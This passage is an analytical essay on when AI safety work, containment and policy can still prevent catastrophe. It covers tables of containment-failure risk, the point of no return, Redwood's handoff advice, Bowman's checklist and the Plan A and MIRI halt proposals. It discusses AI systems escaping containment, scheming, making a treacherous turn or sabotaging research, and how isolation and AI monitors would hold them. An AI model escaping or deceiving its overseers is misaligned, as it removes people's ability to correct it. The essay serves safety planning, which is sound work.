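| Months waited | Risk on release | Total risk if containment fails at 0.5% a month | At 2% a month | At 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
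| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% | 20% | 38% |
| 6 | 7.5% | 10% | 18% | 51% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 8% | 20% | 63% |
| 12 | 1.9% | 8% | 23% | 72% |

If containment has a 2% chance of failing each month, the company should wait about six months, which cuts the total risk from 30% to about 18%. After that, the work still makes the release safer, but not by enough to offset the growing chance that containment has already failed. Waiting even the single month in the scene cuts the total risk by almost five percentage points.

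A containment failure makes things worse only if the release would have gone well, since otherwise there would have been a catastrophe anyway. The company should therefore keep waiting as long as

$$\frac{\text{monthly fall in release risk}}{\text{chance of a safe release}} > \text{monthly failure rate}.$$

At the start, the release risk is falling by about 6.9 percentage points a month and the chance of a safe release is 70%, so the left-hand side (the first figure divided by the second) is about 10% a month. If containment fails at a higher rate than that, waiting doesn't help at all. After six months, the left-hand side has dropped to about 1.9%, just under the 2% failure rate.

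These numbers are all invented, and nobody knows the failure rate for a superintelligence. Failures that are rare per run can still add up quickly. KTVU reports that Anthropic found three incidents in 141,000 evaluation runs, or about one in every 47,000. At that rate, a company that ran its system a thousand times a day would have an incident about every seven weeks. However, conditions in those evaluations were very different from those in the isolated cluster, and the incidents weren't catastrophic.

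Rivals shorten the best wait much as weak containment does. Suppose there is also a 3% chance each month that a rival causes a catastrophe, and that releasing the company's own system would end this danger. The best wait falls from six months to about two, with a total risk of about 27%. The company would be releasing a system that its researchers could still have made much safer.

The timing of failures matters as well. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to find a way out quickly if there is one. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of escaping on its first day and no chance after that. That first-day risk would be a strong reason not to build it. But if it hadn't escaped after a day on the cluster, keeping it there would add no risk of escape, and the company should do so for as long as the work helped. People would have to be sure that it hadn't escaped, though, and a clever system might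 escape without leaving any sign.

Stricter isolation is worthwhile only if the company is willing to wait long enough before releasing the system. Suppose restricting the researchers' contact with the system would cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.5% a month, but the release risk would then take six months to halve instead of three. If the company releases the system after three months, stricter isolation raises the total risk from 20% to 22%, because the researchers get less done. If it waits 17 months, stricter isolation lowers the total risk to about 12%, which looser isolation couldn't achieve however long the company waited.

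## When different kinds of safety work stop being useful

The company's month starts when its superintelligence exists, but its best chance to prevent a catastrophe may have passed long before. Suppose the researchers discover that the system is misaligned and nobody knows how to fix it. If several rivals will finish similar systems within weeks and don't believe the researchers' warning, keeping this system on its cluster won't prevent a catastrophe. Someone would have had to persuade the rivals or their governments years earlier.

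### The point of no return

In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people should plan around the point of no return, the day when those trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before an AI takes political control of anything. He was thinking partly about careers, since someone who spends six years gaining qualifications before starting safety work will achieve little if the point of no return comes in year five.

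In one of his three examples, which is close to the company's situation, a superhuman AI is still confined, nobody can align it, and other developers will soon build and deploy their own. Even if those AIs then took years to conquer the world, people could no longer do much about it.

In another example, fairly weak AIs spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than alignment methods, and they make so much money that nobody can win a political fight to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. Safety researchers wish they had built a political movement when there was less opposition. In the remaining example, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments and AI companies won't take the risk seriously. The safety researchers may also have split into factions or become worse at reasoning.

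Neither economic dependence nor damaged public debate requires a superintelligence, so in those cases the closure claim puts the closing date too late.

Economic dependence is hard to date, though. One writer distinguishes between an earlier point, when people no longer want to turn AIs off, and a later one, when AIs can stop them from doing so. In a mild example of the first, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because people liked it. A critic objected that people who lack the political will to turn back today might regain it, for instance if mass unemployment brought an anti-AI government to power. The writer replied that the earlier point comes only when no independent will to govern AI is left. That definition is reasonable, but people at the time might not be able to tell whether the will had disappeared permanently.

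### A falling ball and two nets

A commenter under Kokotajlo's post had a more basic objection, that a point of no return exists only relative to some way of intervening. Imagine trying to stop a falling 1 kg ball from hitting the ground. It gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. If a net can stop a ball with up to $X$ units, the last moment at which the net will work is

$$t = \frac{X}{9.8} \text{ seconds}.$$

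A net that can stop 9.8 units works for the first second of the fall, and one twice as strong works for the first two. A ball dropped from ten meters lands after about 1.4 seconds, so it passes a point of no return before landing if the net is the weak one, but not if it is the strong one. The commenter added that nobody could use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because that point depends on the net's strength.

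Kokotajlo agreed but said his definition already allowed for this, since it refers to a particular group of people and their influence. He also clarified that he measures the loss against the group's current influence, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone.

The critic still doubted that there would be any identifiable day. He thought people had been losing influence all along, including when OpenAI launched and in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment. Kokotajlo's post had mentioned that influence might disappear gradually, and might already be doing so, but the critic thought this should have been the main point. Another commenter defended the single date as a useful simplification, comparing it to the last day on which a launch could still deflect an asteroid, which comes well before the asteroid hits.

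That commenter also noted that the point of no return depends heavily on what counts as possible. In principle, someone could type out the code for a safe superintelligence at any time. In practice, the point comes when people no longer know how to do anything that would work in time. Researchers can therefore move that point by learning how to do more, as well as try to finish before it.

The critic is right that the window has no single closing date, and Kokotajlo is right that people should plan around their chances to act. Together, these points suggest setting a separate closing date for each kind of safety work.

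### Closing dates

The table does this for a company that contains its system before deciding whether to release it. The entries are judgements based on the arguments so far, because nobody has observed any of these events.

| Kind of work | What ends its usefulness | When this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Basic alignment theory | Developers settle the system's design, or AIs overtake people at theory | Usually before ASI arrives |
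| Training methods | The last retraining before release or handoff | After, if containment holds |
| Tests | The decision they should inform, or the system learning to game them | After, unless the system games them sooner |
| Security and containment | A system that can break through them starts running | Before or at arrival, though people can make repairs for as long as the system stays contained |
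| Decisions on release | The release itself, or a rival's release that makes the decision irrelevant | After, possibly by only a day |
| Law and treaties | Governments can no longer agree on rules or enforce them | Before, for most new agreements; possibly after, for enforcing old ones |
| Questions of value | Someone makes the answers permanent | After, possibly by decades |

Containment work has an early deadline because training itself can be dangerous. Redwood Research points out that a system might be misaligned for part of its training even if it ends up aligned, so developers would want to control it throughout. Redwood also thinks training a system too capable to control is risky even for a developer with good tests for scheming, because the developer might find that the system is scheming and irrationally deploy it anyway.

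Work on laws and treaties may also start too early. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, someone argued that AI risk should stay out of mainstream politics for as long as possible, because balanced solutions are harder to find once two parties are fighting over an issue. A Dutch commenter replied that both American parties were ignoring the problem at the time, so a fight that one side might win would be an improvement.

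Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence can't be studied safely would change the entries for training methods and tests to "at arrival" or earlier.

A closing date is also different from the last useful day to start. If work takes time to pay off, then

$$\text{latest useful start} = \text{closing date} - \text{time the work takes}.$$

Suppose the company expects to have a superintelligence in 36 months and to decide on its release a month later. With some invented durations, the latest starts would be:

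| Work | Must be ready by | Takes | Latest useful start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new theory of alignment | Month 24 | 60 months | Three years ago |
| A treaty | Month 30 | 36 months | Six months ago |
| A secure cluster | Month 34 | 18 months | Month 16 |
| A new test for deception | Month 37 | 6 months | Month 31 |

On this schedule, it is already too late to start on the theory or the treaty, even though superintelligence is three years away. But the schedule is uncertain. If there is a 25% chance that superintelligence takes ten years instead, a theory started today could be ready in time in that case. The theory might therefore be worth funding, even though it would probably come too late.

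### Working early and working late

Kokotajlo's post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about existential risks in general. Ord's example is climate change, where the effects come long after their causes, so people could pass the point of no return well before the worst damage. He recommends focusing on when people can still act rather than when the disaster happens.

This is a reason to start before the disaster looks close, but it doesn't determine how early. Another commenter on the post noted that people can do more to avoid catastrophe now than they will be able to later, but they know little about what they are trying to avoid and will learn more with time.

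Whether to do safety work now or save it for later depends partly on how likely the later opportunity is. Suppose a month of work on tests would be twice as useful once the company has its system, because researchers would then know what they were testing. If there is only a 40% chance that the company will wait a month, a later month is worth $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ of a month's work today, so the work should be done now. If the chance is above 50%, it is better to save the work for later. The pauses of months or years that Bostrom recommends would make late work very attractive, but the pauses companies took in 2026 were mostly much shorter.

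Some work is also less likely to be made useless by what people learn later. A secure building is useful for almost any design of AI, so the company loses little by starting on it early. A tool for reading the internal workings of one kind of network could be useless if the superintelligence is built differently.

### Spending a limited delay

A developer with limited lead time also has to decide when to use it. Redwood Research's advice to wait near the highest capability level that is somewhat safe applies to short delays. With about ten years, Redwood would spend some of the time slowing progress throughout, some at the highest level before the handoff, and some after the handoff, so that the AIs in charge aren't rushed. With several decades, it would slow the whole process or possibly pause right away. People could use such a pause to try strategies that don't rely on AI, such as whole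 brain emulation (running a copy of a human mind on a computer).

Its case for slowing down is less certain if progress would be very slow anyway. If AI took 20 years to go from doubling the productivity of software engineers to automating AI research, and another 20 to become clearly superhuman, extra delay might not be worth the lives lost in the meantime.

Redwood expects developers to find it easier to gain more time once AIs are more capable, presumably because the danger will be easier to see, but acknowledges that it could become harder. Kokotajlo's example of economic dependence suggests that it will, since more capable AIs also make more money for people who oppose a slowdown. The answer matters a lot for when to do political work, but current evidence doesn't settle it.

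Redwood also thinks most of the lead time should go to work before the handoff, with some left for the AIs afterwards. Suppose a developer has six months of lead time. The chance that the handoff goes wrong starts at 40% and halves with every three months of preparation. The chance that the AIs run out of time is 30% if they get none of the lead time, and halves with each month they get.

| Months before the handoff | Months left for the AIs | Handoff goes wrong | AIs run out of time | Total risk |
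|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 40% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 20% | 4% | 23% |
| 4 | 2 | 16% | 7.5% | 22% |
| 5 | 1 | 13% | 15% | 26% |
| 6 | 0 | 10% | 30% | 37% |

With these invented numbers, the developer should spend about four months preparing. The AIs need less time because they work much faster. Redwood also sees little point in waiting for AIs that work 500 times faster than people rather than 20 times, because people would need at least a few months to prepare a safe handoff either way, and that would take up most of the time.

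Redwood advises that developers shouldn't delay the handoff over failures that people would be sure to notice and that wouldn't do serious harm. In that case, the developer could let the AIs start while people keep working alongside them. Redwood also worries that companies will put off preparing for a handoff because it sounds frightening, but continue to build more capable AIs, which Redwood considers more dangerous. It expects testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months for it, and much easier if they have a few years.

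All of this advice assumes that most human research stops being useful around the handoff, when people become too slow to contribute much. Redwood wants the handoff to happen before superintelligence, so under its plan people would stop doing most safety research before superintelligence arrives.

### A checklist for a developer

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, has written a checklist of what a company like his would need to do. He presents it as his own view, not a commitment by Anthropic. It divides the work into three periods according to what the company's best models can do.

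In the first, no AI can yet replace a person in every remote job. Most checklist items belong here. The company has to align its models well enough to get useful research out of them, and surround them with safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if the models tried to cause it. It has to protect the models from theft and help society prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks. It should also start writing tests for the next level of danger while they still seem premature, because a good test takes many attempts. Finally, it should prepare for a pause of unknown length, although Anthropic has since withdrawn the commitment to pause that this item was supposed to support.

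In the second period, AIs can do all remote work but aren't yet dramatically better than people. The company uses them as researchers to work out how to align much more capable systems. Bowman thinks either alignment or something almost as hard, such as corrigibility, must be completely solved before this period ends. People's main job is to understand the research well enough to judge it. Progress may be so fast that the company needs to test its models almost constantly, and the period could end abruptly if AIs begin to improve themselves quickly.

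The third period begins when models are broadly superhuman and people are starting to use them for high-stakes work. Bowman lists nothing for the company to do at that point, because he thinks it would be unlikely to recover from major errors and automated systems would be better at any remaining research. These reasons are weaker versions of premises 3 and 2 of the dilemma, so his checklist comes close to the closure claim. He makes an exception for decisions about how to use the technology, which he hopes the company will help hand to legitimate institutions.

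People are already using the models when the third period begins, so the checklist has no separate period for a finished superintelligence on an isolated cluster. A company that followed the checklist would probably treat the month as part of the second period, or skip it.

One commenter objected to moving quickly from the second period to the third. He wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more, during which people would rely on trustworthy AIs about as capable as top human experts. Those AIs could recommend what to do next, which might be a longer delay. He thought the US government and its allies should stop everyone from building anything smarter in the meantime. Someone replied that the government probably couldn't enforce a worldwide ban, at least without using its AIs unsafely.

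### Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026, the United States and China arrange such a delay, moving superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors, who include Kokotajlo, call it "Plan A" because it describes what they think should happen, not what they expect. Thomas Larsen, another author, told Axios in *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

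Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains how the delay would work:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones.
2. They move the chips to data centers that each side can inspect, so that neither has to trust the other.
3. They set a limit on how capable AIs may be, and raise it together in the early 2030s.
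4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use huge numbers of them for alignment research.
5. Once they are very sure that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give them control over things like nuclear weapons. People continue to make ordinary policy.

During the pause, safety would depend mainly on containment. The data centers' network connections would be so slow that copying an AI out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behavior. Alexander says none of this would hold a true superintelligence, which is why the countries pause before building one.

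In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo explained why he thinks developers need years. They can't just fix each problem as it appears, because an AI might make a treacherous turn. Training methods may also change several times on the way to superintelligence, and developers might have to stop and start again after some of the changes. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs working at a hundred times human speed could solve the problem in a few years.

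But the delay can't last forever. Alexander worries most that the agreement would collapse. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons effectively broke down over Ukraine in 2023, and he says the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could also use hidden chips to build dangerous AI in secret, which the AI Futures Project calculates would take more than a decade. As algorithms improve, people may eventually train such an AI with only as much computing equipment as a university has, which would be nearly impossible to police. A small laboratory might reach that point sooner by discovering a new method. A long delay also leaves more time for other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

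Plan A therefore assumes that the window for research stays open as long as the agreement holds, probably one or two decades. The window for making the agreement is much shorter. In the scenario described in the interview, a US president chooses Plan A in 2028 or 2029. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare, so engineers would need to start by about 2026 or 2027 for a deal in 2028.

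In Plan A, the important date for human alignment research is the handover, when aligned AIs take charge of preventing disasters. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the scenario, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure a superintelligence would be safe, people should give them the time. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan would allow the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment were still unsolved in 2040.

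The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at between 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments did. Together, these estimates give only about a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people won't solve these problems in time.

### An agreement to stop sooner

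*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes stopping dangerous advances in AI capabilities while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The agreement would last until AI development could continue without the risk of catastrophe, however long that took.

One would expect this response from people who think the window closes when a superintelligence arrives. If nobody can correct the system afterwards, they have to delay it until they know how to build it safely. A successful halt would also give people more time for almost every kind of work in the table of closing dates. For example, a new theory of alignment that takes five years to develop would no longer be finished three years too late.

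A halt would avoid one of the main risks in Plan A, that AIs as capable as the best human researchers might escape or sabotage the research. But it would leave more of the research to people and today's AIs. If Kokotajlo is right that human researchers would probably need more than a decade, an agreement to halt might have to last longer than Alexander expects the Plan A agreement to hold.

Any long delay could also make the race faster if the agreement failed. Kokotajlo points out that the world would keep making chips during the delay, so developers might return to the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Safety researchers would know more but might have much less time to use it. Plan A proposes that, if the deal breaks down, the countries destroy the data centers they have built since it began. They would have to cooperate on dismantling their most valuable equipment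 just when they had stopped trusting each other.
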